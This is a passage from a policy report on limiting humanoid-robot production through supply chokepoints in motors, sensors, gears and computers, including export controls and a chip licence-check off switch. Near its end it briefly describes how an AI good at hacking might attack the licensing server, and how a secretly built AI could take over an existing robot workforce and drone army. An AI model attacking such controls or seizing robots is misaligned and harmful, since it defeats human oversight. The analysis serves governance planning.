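Motor makers have known these techniques for decades. McKinsey rates the supply risk for joint motors and their power electronics as low, because factories already make both in large numbers for electric cars, industrial machines and consumer electronics. Suppliers still have to adapt and certify the motors and power electronics for humanoids.

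### Who makes them

Worldwide sales of electric motors came to about $166 billion in 2025. Even if each of the 18,000 humanoids that IDC counted that year had contained $10,000 worth of motors, humanoids would have accounted for about 0.1% of those sales.

The market for servo motors is smaller, but many firms share it. The five largest makers hold about 45% of the world market for AC servo motors, the usual kind in factories, according to *세계의 AC 서보 모터 시장*, a summary from GII Korea, which sells market research. They are Yaskawa, Mitsubishi and Fanuc in Japan, Siemens in Germany and Inovance in China. Fanuc and Yaskawa also build robot arms, so no outside supplier could withhold servo motors from them.

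China's own market is more concentrated. Inovance had 30.9% of sales of general-purpose servo systems there in 2025, while XINJE (2025) claims second place among mainland brands in 2024 with only 3.67%. Inovance's products for humanoids include frameless motors, drives and roller screws. But it also makes 40% of China's integrated lift controllers and is the country's largest independent supplier of motor controllers for electric cars, so cutting its total output would hurt builders and carmakers as well as robot makers.

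Coreless motors are the most likely chokepoint among motors. Tesla's Optimus had 12 of them in each hand in 2024. Maxon in Switzerland, Faulhaber in Germany and Portescap in the United States together hold more than 70% of the world market, according to Cheung (2025) in *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*. China's robot standards committee has named coreless motors as a technology to master, partly to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Chinese firms such as MOONS' and DINGS' already make them, although Cheung thinks China still relies mostly on foreign suppliers for the most advanced ones. A robot maker that lost its supply could use small iron-cored motors like those in drones, but the robot's fingers would be bulkier or move less smoothly.

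The best encoders come mainly from Japan and Germany. Foreign firms, led by Tamagawa Seiki and Heidenhain, have nearly half of the Chinese market, according to Cheung, and the largest Chinese maker, Yuheng Optics, has about 9%. Nikon's *Absolute Encoders* claims the top share in Japan for encoders that report the correct angle as soon as the power comes on. Nikon has shipped over 12 million of them for robots, machine tools and chip-making equipment. McKinsey rates encoders as a medium risk. The manufacturing capacity exists, but not every model responds quickly and reliably enough for a robot that has to balance on two legs.

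Cameras and lidar come from the car and electronics industries. *US$6.59B Market Opportunity for Sensors in Humanoid Robots by 2037* (El Alami, 2026) lists Sony, Hesai, Livox and Ouster among the firms that supply both carmakers and humanoid makers. Hesai and RoboSense, both Chinese, lead the world market for car lidar. Lidar is also used in robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, according to *Camsense, the Giant of LiDAR for Robotic Vacuums*, by the investment column 港股解码. Robots can also work without lidar. Tesla reportedly uses only cameras for vision in both its cars and Optimus.

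### Why force sensors are scarce

A six-axis force sensor measures push or pull in three directions and twist around three axes. In a wrist it helps a robot fit parts together, and in an ankle it helps with balance. The usual design is a metal body that bends very slightly under load. Strain gauges, which are thin foil strips whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch, are glued to it. A load in any one direction affects several gauges at once, so the manufacturer needs a grid of 36 numbers to turn six signals into six measurements:

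measured loads = 6 × 6 calibration matrix × gauge signals

A technician finds those numbers by applying known loads in many directions and recording the signals. Every sensor needs its own grid, because the gauges never sit in exactly the same place on any two sensors. MarketPublishers' *Global Robot 6-axis Force Torque Sensor Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* adds that workers still do some of the gluing by hand.

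McKinsey rates these sensors as high risk. Few firms supply them, little of the production is automated, and expanding output requires more calibration equipment as well as more machine tools. Cars and phones don't use them, so no larger industry has paid to bring down their price. El Alami explains that most go into industrial and medical robot arms and that manufacturers make them in small numbers, as precision instruments.

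McKinsey gives the same rating to linear-force sensors and to tactile sensors, which measure touch across a surface. Tactile sensors pose a different problem because start-ups are trying many designs and none has become standard. A government could hardly build a control around a part whose design is not yet settled.

### Bottleneck or chokepoint

A bottleneck is a stage where output falls short of demand, whatever the reason. It is temporary if money and a year or two of work can fix it. A chokepoint lasts only if newcomers can't match the existing producers even when high prices give them a strong incentive to try. ASML's lithography machines meet that condition. Force sensors probably don't, because the main obstacles are slow manual work and small orders.

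If only a few firms could ever make a part, a surge in demand should push its price up and keep it there. Humanoid shipments grew about sixfold in 2025, but the founder of Link-Touch, a Beijing sensor maker, told Qiao (2025, *Mass Production Nears for Six-Axis Force Sensors Vital to Humanoid Robots*) that the production cost of six-axis sensors fell by 30% in the first half of that year.

In December the Chinese robot maker Fourier went further with a new six-axis force sensor. Qiao (2025), in *Fourier’s New Six-Axis Robot Sensor to Cost Just Half as Much as Rivals’*, cites an insider who expected it to cost under $710, about half the usual price. The sensor measures bending with light instead of glued gauges, and machines can do much of the calibration. At the usual price, a set of four for the wrists and ankles costs about $5,700 (CNY 40,000), or 8–13% of the CNY 300,000–500,000 that MERICS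 gives as the average price of a Chinese industrial humanoid. At Fourier's expected price, the set would cost about $2,800.

Link-Touch's market share makes six-axis force sensors look like more of a chokepoint than they are. The company had about 62% of the Chinese market for six-axis sensors in humanoids in 2024 and 72.6% in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Cheng in *Link-Touch draws backing from CATL, Agibot as force sensors gain traction*. But it only began delivering sensors for humanoids in 2024. It now has a fully automated line running at nearly 90% of capacity, and plans to copy its lines until it can make 200,000 six-axis sensors a year, enough for 50,000 humanoids with four each. Its rivals include ATI Industrial Automation in the United States, which leads the world market, and the Chinese firm Kunwei, which Cheung reports makes comparable sensors for 30% less.

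Custom orders are still slowing mass production. Robot makers each want a different shape, weight and connection, and they keep changing their requirements. An executive at the robot maker AgiBot told Qiao's publication, Yicai, that one month's specifications might be obsolete the next. This problem should shrink as designs settle. Until then, a government could exploit the shortage, but doing so would raise prices and give investors another reason to build the missing factories.

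Many humanoids are evidently already built without a full set of four six-axis force sensors. Link-Touch expects to ship 30,000 to 40,000 of these sensors in 2026. If it keeps its share of the Chinese market, Chinese humanoid makers will buy at most about 55,000 that year. Fitting four to each of the nearly 25,000 humanoids that IDC counted in the first half of the year alone would have taken about 100,000.

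Cheung gives a much higher figure of 70,000 six-axis sensors from Link-Touch in the first half of 2025. This appears to be a misreading, because Qiao's interview gives the same number for force and torque sensors in general and describes the six-axis ones as only just entering small-batch production.

### Working around poor sensors

A robot can estimate force from the current in its motors. The controller multiplies the current by the motor's torque per amp and by the gear ratio, then subtracts friction and the torque needed to move the arm. The remaining torque must come from contact with something. If 3 newton-metres remain at the elbow, the hand 60 cm away is pressing with about 5 newtons, the weight of half a kilogram.

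Friction makes this method less accurate in joints with high gear ratios. If the friction estimate is wrong by 0.05 newton-metres at the motor, the error in the estimated hand force is 0.5 newtons with a ratio of 6 to 1, which is accurate enough for most handling. At 100 to 1 the error is about 8 newtons, enough to crush a soft fruit. The method therefore suits quasi-direct-drive joints much better than joints with strain-wave gears.

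Robots with strain-wave gears can measure joint torque with a second encoder, which is easier to buy than a scarce force sensor. A loaded gear twists slightly, so the difference between the motor's angle and the joint's angle shows how much torque the gear is carrying. In a gear with a stiffness of 10,000 newton-metres per radian, a twist of one arcminute corresponds to about 3 newton-metres of torque.

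Cheap cameras can give robots a sense of touch. A small camera sits behind a soft, marked pad in the fingertip, and software works out the force from how far the marks move when the pad presses on an object. The camera can be the kind phone makers buy by the million. The pads wear out, though, and the camera makes the fingertip bulky.

Better control software can also make up for poor sensors. Engineers train a controller on thousands of simulated robots, each with slightly different friction, delays and sensor errors, so that it learns movements that work despite these differences. Four-legged robots with controllers trained this way have crossed rough ground using only joint encoders and a balance sensor.

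It may work less well for hands. Link-Touch's founder, Liu Wuyue, argues in Cheng's article that cameras and arms can only get a tool roughly into place, and that precise work depends on measuring force. Liu adds that contact forces are harder to simulate than movements, so developers need real robots with force sensors to collect training data. Liu sells those sensors, but the point about simulation is reasonable. But a developer might need force sensors on only a few hundred robots that collect data, and could leave them off most of the robots it sells. Withholding the sensors would then delay skilled manipulation more than it reduced the number of robots.

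### Many firms, mostly in one country

Production is more concentrated by country than by firm. Stanford University's review finds that factories in China make most key robot components at scale, including many that firms elsewhere designed. According to MERICS, China has 63% of the key companies in the humanoid supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that a common type of robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and that even American-made components rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials.

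China leads in volume more than in quality. A Chinese ranking cited by MERICS, covering motors, reducers, screws and sensors, gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The United States would therefore have little to withhold in these categories. China could in principle license many of the factories involved, but the licensing would also cover parts for cars and appliances.

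It may still be possible to limit robot production even though motors come from many suppliers. A robot needs all of its essential parts, so a regulator would need to control only one that makers can't replace. Motors, encoders and cameras are poor candidates.

### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Motors and drives | Encoders | Six-axis force sensors | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect production? | Low | Low | Low | Low |
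| Can suppliers exclude buyers? | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Can regulators count them usefully? | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Do few firms supply them? | Low; medium for coreless motors | Medium for the best ones | Medium, falling | Low for cameras, medium for lidar |
| Do robots take most of the supply? | Low | Low | High | Low |

A factory that makes motors for robots looks much the same from outside as one that makes them for washing machines. Ordinary motors and cameras are sold by so many distributors that one supplier's refusal to sell would have little effect. High-grade encoders are easier to withhold, but doing so would also deprive machine-tool makers of them.

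Force sensors score high on only one criterion, which is that most of them go into robots. Counting them would reveal little about the number of robots, since one humanoid may have four and another none. Their factories are also small and easy to miss. Link-Touch supplies most of the six-axis sensors in Chinese humanoids, and its production base covers just over 10,000 square metres, about a fifth the size of Laifual's new gear plant.

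## The computers inside robots

A robot's main computer is the part most like the chips that governments already control. Most robots have only one, and few factories can make the fastest ones. The manufacturer could also program the computer to stop working without a valid licence, whereas nobody can switch off a gear or a magnet after selling it. But a robot doesn't need a very good computer. A car or phone chip is often enough, and a data centre can do much of the computing over a network.

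### What a robot computes on board

Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, divides a humanoid's software into four layers. The lowest connects the software to the motors and sensors. The next controls movement in real time and needs the shortest possible delay. Perception and planning, such as recognising a cup and choosing a grasp, can take slightly longer. High-level reasoning, such as working out how to clear a table, can take longer still. Maheshwari doesn't say how long, but typical figures are:

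| Job | Runs per second | Delay it tolerates | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | 10,000 or more | Under 1 millisecond | In each joint |
| Joint position and balance reflexes | 500–1,000 | A few milliseconds | On board |
| Walking and grasping | 50–200 | Tens of milliseconds | On board, or partly on a nearby server |
| Vision and movement planning | 5–30 | 0.1–0.5 seconds | On board or in a data centre |
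| Task planning and speech | Once every few seconds | Seconds | In a data centre |

Balance is hard to move off the robot. A robot that starts to tip falls like a pole standing on end, and its lean grows roughly like this:

growth in lean = e^(delay ÷ √(height of centre of mass ÷ gravity))

If the centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, the square root is 0.3 seconds. A delay of 20 milliseconds lets the lean grow by 7%, and a delay of 100 milliseconds by 39%. After one second the formula gives 27 times the original lean, so the robot would have fallen.

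Distance alone is not a serious problem for controlling a robot from a data centre, since a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre and back. But wireless links add more delay and sometimes drop out for half a second, so a walking robot needs an onboard computer to handle its reflexes.

Those reflexes take very little computing. Engineers often train a policy network, a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements, to control walking. A network with a million weights, running 50 times a second with two operations per weight, needs 100 million operations a second, far fewer than any modern phone can perform.

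Handling objects takes much larger networks, but these don't have to run before every movement. π0, a policy network from the American company Physical Intelligence, has about three billion weights and produces up to 50 movements per run. In 2024 the company measured one run at 73 milliseconds on a gaming graphics card, plus 13 milliseconds when the robot connected to the card over Wi-Fi. The robot can carry out one batch of movements while the card computes the next. Most of a robot's computing could therefore happen outside its body, as long as the robot can balance by itself and stop safely when the connection fails.

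### The main robot computers in 2026

Nvidia's Jetson modules are the best-known robot computers. The newest generation, Thor, went on sale in August 2025, and Nvidia names 1X, Boston Dynamics, Fanuc and Amazon Robotics among the companies building on it. The fastest module, the T5000, cost $2,999 at launch, and the slower T4000 cost $1,999, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. Nvidia plans to add two smaller modules, the T3000 and T2000, in early 2027, partly because memory has become expensive.

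A foundry is a company that makes chips that other firms design. A label such as "8 nm" names a generation of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

| Computer | Advertised speed, trillion operations per second | Price | Process and foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 | 2,070 (4-bit) | $2,999 | Not stated; TSMC makes Nvidia's data-centre chips of the same generation |
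| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, the previous generation | 275 (8-bit) | About $2,000 | 8 nm, Samsung |
| Tesla's 2019 car computer | 144 (8-bit) | Not sold separately | 14 nm, Samsung |
| Horizon Robotics Journey 6P | 560 (8-bit) | Not public | 7 nm, reportedly TSMC |
| Huawei Ascend 310 | 22 (8-bit) | Not public | 12 nm, originally TSMC |
| Rockchip RK3588 | 6 (8-bit) | Complete boards from about $100 | 8 nm, Samsung |

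The advertised speeds are not directly comparable. Nvidia's 2,070 trillion is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. With 8-bit numbers and no skipping, Maheshwari's figures give 517 trillion. If Horizon also counts without skipping, its car chip may be about as fast as the T5000 in raw arithmetic. Nvidia claims that Thor has 7.5 times the computing power of Orin, but in Maheshwari's tests Thor ran GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's policy network for humanoids, only 2.7 times as fast.

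Tesla puts the same family of computers in Optimus as in its cars. In October 2025, Elon Musk said that both Samsung and TSMC would make the next one, AI5, so neither foundry alone could cut off Tesla's supply.

Chinese robot makers have several alternatives to Nvidia. D-Robotics, which Horizon spun off, advertises robot computers that perform 80 to 560 trillion operations a second. XPeng puts three of its own car chips in its humanoid Iron. American sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but the Chinese foundry SMIC has since made 7 nm chips for Huawei's phones. Many cheap robots need much less computing power. The basic version of Unitree's G1 humanoid has an ordinary eight-core processor, and Unitree adds a Jetson Orin only in the version for researchers.

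### A robot module and a data-centre chip

Nvidia's H100, the chip in the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier, is faster than a T5000 but not hugely so.

| | Jetson T5000 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 517 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 3.8 |
| Data read from memory per second | 273 GB | 3,350 GB | 12 |
| Maximum power | 130 watts | 700 watts | 5.4 |

Memory speed matters because a language model normally reads all its weights from memory for each word or word fragment it produces. A model with seven billion weights takes up 3.5 GB at four bits per weight. A T5000 can read that 78 times a second, which is fast enough for a robot to hold a conversation.

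If all 18,000 humanoids that IDC counted in 2025 had carried a T5000, their combined arithmetic speed would have matched that of about 4,700 H100s, less than a quarter of one such cluster. A million robots would match around 260,000 H100s, or 13 clusters. But robots would be a poor way around limits on training large AI models in data centres, because chips training a model together have to exchange results constantly. Sending one full set of updates for a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, means moving 140 GB. Two H100s in the same server can do that in about 0.2 seconds, while a robot with a wireless link of one gigabit a second would need 19 minutes. Compression would help, but the robot's link is several thousand times slower.

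### Where American export rules stop

US export rules don't generally require a licence for robot modules, even after the government tightened them in November 2026. The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillion operations per second × bits per number

Not counting the gain from skipping zeros, Nvidia's T5000 does 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,140 (1,035 × 4). An H100 scores about 15,800. Under thresholds that date from October 2023, US export controls cover chips that score 4,800 or more. They cover slower chips only if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. The controls don't cover the T5000, because it scores below 4,800 and Nvidia sells it for robots. But a successor only 16% faster would reach the threshold.

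Before the November rule, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in a data centre in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. The rule restricts chip sales to such data centres and makes sellers check who owns or controls their customers, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In the first reported effects, Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers were told to suspend server shipments to the four Asian countries, as Morales (2026) describes in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

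The US government may extend the controls to chips for robots. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported that officials were considering tighter rules for Jetson processors, possibly including Orin and the much weaker Nano, but had not decided which models to cover, if any. Until now the government has mostly favoured robot chips. The Body Problem points out that it exempted chips for factory robots from the 25% tariff it put on some semiconductors in January 2026.

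American rules already affect Chinese robot chips indirectly. Since January 2025, foundries such as TSMC have had to presume that any chip made on a 16 nm or newer process is a controlled data-centre chip. An approved designer or packaging firm can show otherwise, for example by confirming that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Johnson adds that the November rule requires foreign foundries to investigate their customers. A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make its robot chips must therefore pass these checks, even if the chips are too slow to fall under the export controls.

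### A count and an off switch

The main computer is a better guide to the number of robots than any part discussed so far. If a humanoid maker buys 10,000 T5000 modules, it will build roughly 10,000 humanoids. The count is imperfect because Iron has three main chips, and Jetson modules also go into shop cameras, traffic systems and, according to Nvidia, Caterpillar's construction and mining equipment. A regulator would need to know the buyer as well as the number sold.

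A licence check would give regulators some control after the sale. It could work like this:

1. The chip maker writes a secret key into each chip and enters the chip's identity in a registry.
2. The robot maker records which robot contains that chip.
3. Once a month, the robot's computer uses the key to prove its identity to a licensing server. The server sends back a signed licence, valid for 30 days on that chip only.
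4. When the robot starts up, the computer loads the movement software only if the licence is valid.

Phone makers already use a similar method to make stolen phones useless. Jetson modules can also prevent software from starting if it lacks the right digital signature. Much of the hardware therefore exists, but the registry, the server and the legal power to refuse a licence do not.

A monthly licence check would cover smuggled robots as well as registered ones, and a government could use it to shrink an existing fleet. A robot with an expired licence would have to sit down safely instead of collapsing mid-task. The monthly interval is a compromise, because a shorter one would disable robots in mines and other places with poor connections, and a longer one would let unlicensed robots keep working for longer.

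The owner's simplest way around the check is to replace the computer. To prevent this, the motor drives in the joints could also require a valid licence before they supply any current. But many firms make motor drives, and buyers could avoid the check if even one firm left it out. The licensing server would also be an attractive target, because someone who stole its signing key could license any robot, or perhaps disable millions at once. If the purpose is to protect people from an AI system that is good at hacking, the licensing system would have to withstand attacks by that AI.

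According to *KI-Chip-Exporte* (Schilling, 2026), Nvidia plans stricter checks on where customers use its data-centre chips and who accesses them through the cloud. It is also hiring a chief compliance officer and two other senior officials to deal with alleged smuggling, as Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The same staff and methods could in principle cover robot modules, but location checks would be harder because robots, unlike data centres, move around.

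### Getting by with a worse computer

Losing Thor would not stop most humanoid makers. The older Orin still runs GR00T N1.5 at more than a third of Thor's speed. Nvidia expects the T3000, with a quarter of the T5000's memory, to run such models about as well. It also reports that the Chinese humanoid maker UBTech and the German company Agile Robots cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB, which let them replace a 64 GB Orin with the 32 GB version. Nvidia says these savings take days to achieve, with AI agents doing much of the work. As software improves, a control would therefore have to cover less and less powerful computers.

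Ordinary electronics can already meet the minimum computing needs of a robot. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge, a model that interprets a robot's surroundings and generates its actions, has four billion weights, which fit into 2 GB at four bits each. Many phones have several times that much memory, though they would run the model more slowly. Robot makers could also use desktop computers. CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit* (2025) compares Thor with the DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer with about half Thor's advertised speed. The Spark lacks Thor's connections for cameras and sensors, so a robot maker would have to add them.

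Car chips are the most obvious substitute because their makers designed them for a similar job. They process several camera feeds at once, withstand heat and vibration, and have safety features. Nvidia also sells a car version of Thor. Tesla's 2019 computer could steer a car using 14 nm chips, and SMIC can make chips of that generation and newer. A control strict enough to keep such chips out of robots would have to cover carmakers too.

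EconoTimes notes that robot makers who leave Jetson must revise their software, adapt their models and test everything again, and that Chinese chips may be slower. A slower chip might make a robot pause before each grasp or limit it to simpler models. These problems seem more likely to reduce the quality of robots than the number produced.

Counting computers would also undercount robots if several robots shared one. In one of Maheshwari's tests, a single T5000 handled 16 simultaneous requests to small language and vision models and began each reply in under 200 milliseconds. A warehouse could run the slower jobs of several robots on one such module outside their bodies, with a cheap chip in each robot for balance.

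### What controls on data centres can do

Moving the computing to a data centre makes robots easier to control in some ways. By raw arithmetic, the cluster of 20,000 H100s could replace about 76,000 T5000 modules. Giving 30 million robots a T5000's worth of remote computing each would take around 7.8 million H100s. Even if the robots needed only a tenth as many, inspectors could find the buildings, and the operator or a government could cut the robots off within minutes. The November rule already makes it harder for Chinese companies to run robots from advanced American chips abroad.

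Controls on data centres can also limit who trains the most capable robot models. They work less well for robot models than for language models, because robot models are still fairly small and developers can build on free ones. Nvidia says a developer can adapt Cosmos 3 Edge to a new robot body in about a day. Once someone releases a good model, anyone with a suitable robot can copy it, and later limits on training won't undo the release. If Cotra is right that software is the main obstacle, limits on training could delay useful robots more than any limit on parts, but only until someone releases a good model.

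China has begun to control robot software directly. From 29 December, its Announcement 63, published on 30 November 2026, requires export licences for legged robots' operating systems, simulation tools and model-training systems (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). It also covers platforms that share computing between a robot and the cloud (Mills, 2026, *Legged Robot Exports Restricted by China in New Controls*). The hardware rules mostly leave out two-legged robots, but the software rules include them. A Chinese company may be able to export a humanoid without a licence but need one for the tools used to train it. The software rules will be difficult to enforce because software crosses borders without passing through customs.

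None of these measures limits the number of bodies. A factory can keep building humanoids while their owners wait for better software.

### Scores on the five tests

| Test | High-end robot modules | Any chip good enough for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect production? | Medium | Low |
| Can suppliers exclude buyers? | Medium; high with a working licence check | Low |
| Can regulators count them usefully? | High | Low |
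| Do few firms supply them? | High | Low |
| Do robots take most of the supply? | Medium | Low |

Advanced foundries are easy to find, but an inspector outside one can't tell whether it makes robot chips or phone chips. Modules are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase, so keeping them from a buyer depends heavily on the licence check. The high score for counting assumes that robot makers have no reason to hide their computers or switch to others. A strict cap would give them a reason to do so, and the second column would then describe the market better than the first.

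## How a cap on robots could run through their parts

The most explicit proposal for a robot cap would still allow the United States 80 million robots in 2032. With 20 precision gears each, they would need 1.6 billion gears, at least 130 times what the world now makes in a year. A cap that large would apply to an industry that doesn't exist yet, so today's short list of gear makers is a poor guide to whether anyone could enforce it. The list matters more for a cap of a few hundred thousand robots a year, which governments would have to introduce soon.

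### The cap in Plan A

The proposal comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the American nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI progress, and most other countries soon join them. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a summary from a Japanese consultancy, reports that the authors put the chance that the plan happens at 3–15%.

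The member countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which the other members may monitor. They also use cap-and-trade to keep production of robots and computers from growing more than fourfold a year. Governments issue a fixed total of permits, which holders may buy and sell. By 2032 an American robot permit costs around $200,000, and the number of permits limits robot production more than factories or materials do.

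One reason to limit growth is to preserve the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year while China's grows 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have pulled ahead by a factor of nine. Another reason to cap robots is that, if the agreement collapsed, a country with a huge robot workforce could quickly build new chip factories and rejoin the race.

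The 80 million could be a stock, meaning all the robots in the country, or one year's output. The fourfold rule applies to production, but the scenario's figures for computers fit a stock better. The US computing cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 5 billion H100 chips. Hamamoto reports that the United States gets 35% of the world's computers and robots, which implies a world cap of about 14 billion. World computing power then reaches 60 billion in 2034. If the 14 billion were one year's output, and output quadrupled the next year, the world would already have over 70 billion by the end of 2033.

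These figures may also explain why some summaries give a slower rate. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a cap of one doubling a year. Fourfold annual growth is two doublings a year, but growing from 14 to 60 billion in two years takes about one a year. They may instead mean the whole economy, which they say grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, close to one doubling. The scenario has also been revised since July, so summaries may reflect different versions.

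Plan A caps finished robots, but its rules for chips start further up the supply chain. The few factories that can make AI chips may sell only to licensed customers, and both sides send auditors to check. Neither Hamamoto nor Astral Codex Ten describes anything similar for gears, magnets or motors.

A limit of fourfold growth a year is also very loose. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that humanoid output has been doubling every six months, which is already fourfold a year. They consider this pace unusual and expect it to slow, because output is still tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Forethought expects automated industry to double about once a year at first, which is within the limit. On the accelerating path described earlier, growth would stay within the limit for four and a half years, and by then there would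 be 64 times as many robots.

Plan A's cap is much too high to keep AI systems dependent on people. The United States alone would have 80 million robots, compared with the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that having so many robots makes a secretly built AI more dangerous, because it could take over an existing workforce and drone army. Otherwise it would have to build its own, which others would probably notice.

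### What counts as a robot

A part-based cap, like any other, first needs a definition of a robot. Stanford University's definition starts from an engineered physical entity that can sense itself or the world around it, which is broad enough that it might cover cars and washing machines. Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 factories made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. World output was therefore about 16,000 if only humanoids count as robots, and nearly 50 million if all five types do.

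A regulator could avoid much of this argument by requiring one permit for each powered joint above a certain strength. Vacuum cleaners and most drones would need none, a six-joint arm would need six, and the body of an Optimus would need 28. The threshold could leave out finger joints, which are numerous but weak. Excavators and some other machines would still need exemptions.

Makers would respond by designing robots with fewer joints. A cap of 1.6 billion joints would allow 57 million robots with 28 joints each, or 100 million with 16 joints each, which is enough for two arms on a wheeled base. On a flat factory floor, the wheeled robots could do much of the same work.

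### Choosing the part and licensing its makers

A regulator could not reliably count robots by tracking a single part, because some humanoids have no strain-wave gears and many kinds of chip can serve as the main computer. The regulator could instead count both gears and computers, so that anyone building robots secretly would need uncounted supplies of both. To catch robots with simpler joints, the rules would also have to cover planetary and cycloidal reducers. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that a low- to mid-range humanoid has about 12 strain-wave gears, 6 planetary reducers and 4 cycloidal reducers.

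Licensing could be modeled on Plan A's chip rules. Gear makers would register, sell only to licensed buyers and admit inspectors from the other member countries. Companies that sell machines for cutting and grinding gears would report who buys them, which would help inspectors find new gear factories.

The regulator would have to track much smaller purchases than it does for chips. In Plan A, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, are the first to declare their chips. Within a year, governments account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about $18 million worth. By QYResearch's estimate of the market, 0.001% of a year's strain-wave gear sales is only about $5,000, which would buy enough of Laifual's gears for three humanoids.

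Some sales would still go untraced. The scenario assumes that governments cannot trace about 1% of chip sales to a final location, and that satellite images later reveal half of the missing chips in data centres. One percent of 80 million robots is 800,000, about as many as IDC expects the world to ship in 2030. Satellites wouldn't find these robots if their owners spread them across ordinary warehouses.

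Parts that also have uses outside robots need their own rule. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes an idea from Plan A for consumer chips that might help. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice today's level, governments could cap it, have makers redesign the chips so that nobody can train AI on them, or do both by capping only the chips that hadn't been redesigned. The same approach could work for robot computers, because a chip maker can block movement software on chips meant for other products. It wouldn't work for gears, because a gear made for a telescope can also be used in a robot's elbow.

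### Permits and the reward for cheating

Governments could give permits away or sell them. Plan A charges for them and pays most of the fees from robot and computer permits to American adults as a dividend, starting at $45,000 each in 2032.

If the cap limits the stock of robots, an owner who scraps one could reuse or sell its permit. If it limits output, each permit would cover building one robot and then expire. Counting parts suits a limit on output better, because gear sales show roughly how many robots factories are building but not how many old ones have stopped working. To enforce a limit on stock, the regulator would need separate proof that an owner had scrapped a robot, which it could perhaps get by collecting the robot's computer.

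Most buyers would still want robots at Plan A's permit price. In Forethought's example, a $200,000 permit would lengthen the payback time from five months to fifteen, but the robot would still be an excellent investment.

The same price would make evasion extremely profitable. At Laifual's average price, 20 gears cost about $1,600. If a lack of gears were all that stopped someone from building a robot without a permit, an uncounted set could sell for up to $200,000, or 125 times the normal price. A stricter cap would raise the price of permits and therefore the amount a smuggler could earn.

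### Matching parts to finished robots

Each year, the regulator would have to decide how many gears the makers may sell:

gears allowed = new robots × gears per robot + gears for repairs + gears for other licensed uses

Suppose the American stock of robots quadruples in a year, from 20 million to 80 million. The 60 million new robots would need 1.2 billion gears. If robots working around the clock wear out their gears in about 14 months, most of the 20 million older ones would also need a new set during the year. Those replacements would take up to 400 million gears, bringing the total to as many as 1.6 billion before any other uses.

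If companies used the gears meant for repairs to build new robots, they could exceed the cap by 20 million robots. The regulator could prevent most of this by requiring a worn gear in exchange for every spare. That rule would also stop owners from hoarding spares, though it would cause trouble for owners who couldn't return a gear because their robot had burned or been lost at sea.

A dishonest factory manager could also keep good gears out of the count by recording them as scrap. At an 80% pass rate, about the lowest that Laifual accepts for mass production, a factory rejects 250 gears for every 1,000 it can sell. Inspectors would have to weigh the rejects and watch the factory destroy them.

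Robot makers would record the serial numbers of each robot's gears and computer under its permit. Inspectors could then check robots at random at their worksites. If 1% of robots had no permit, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors can't sample robots in a building they don't know about. Plan A's zones would help, because a large group of robots working outside a zone would look suspicious.

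Inspectors could also check compliance with a cap by looking for assembly plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the figure for car factories. Building 60 million humanoids a year would therefore take about 62 square kilometres of floor, or some 120 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which could not be hidden from satellites. A plant that made 10,000 a year would be easier to hide, because it would need only about 110,000 square feet, the size of a large hardware store.

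The system would therefore be good at catching a country that built millions of robots above its cap, but it could easily miss a company that built a few thousand. That may be acceptable if the aim is to limit the total number of robots, but it would be a serious weakness if a small hidden group of them could do great harm.

### The size of the cap and today's gear industry

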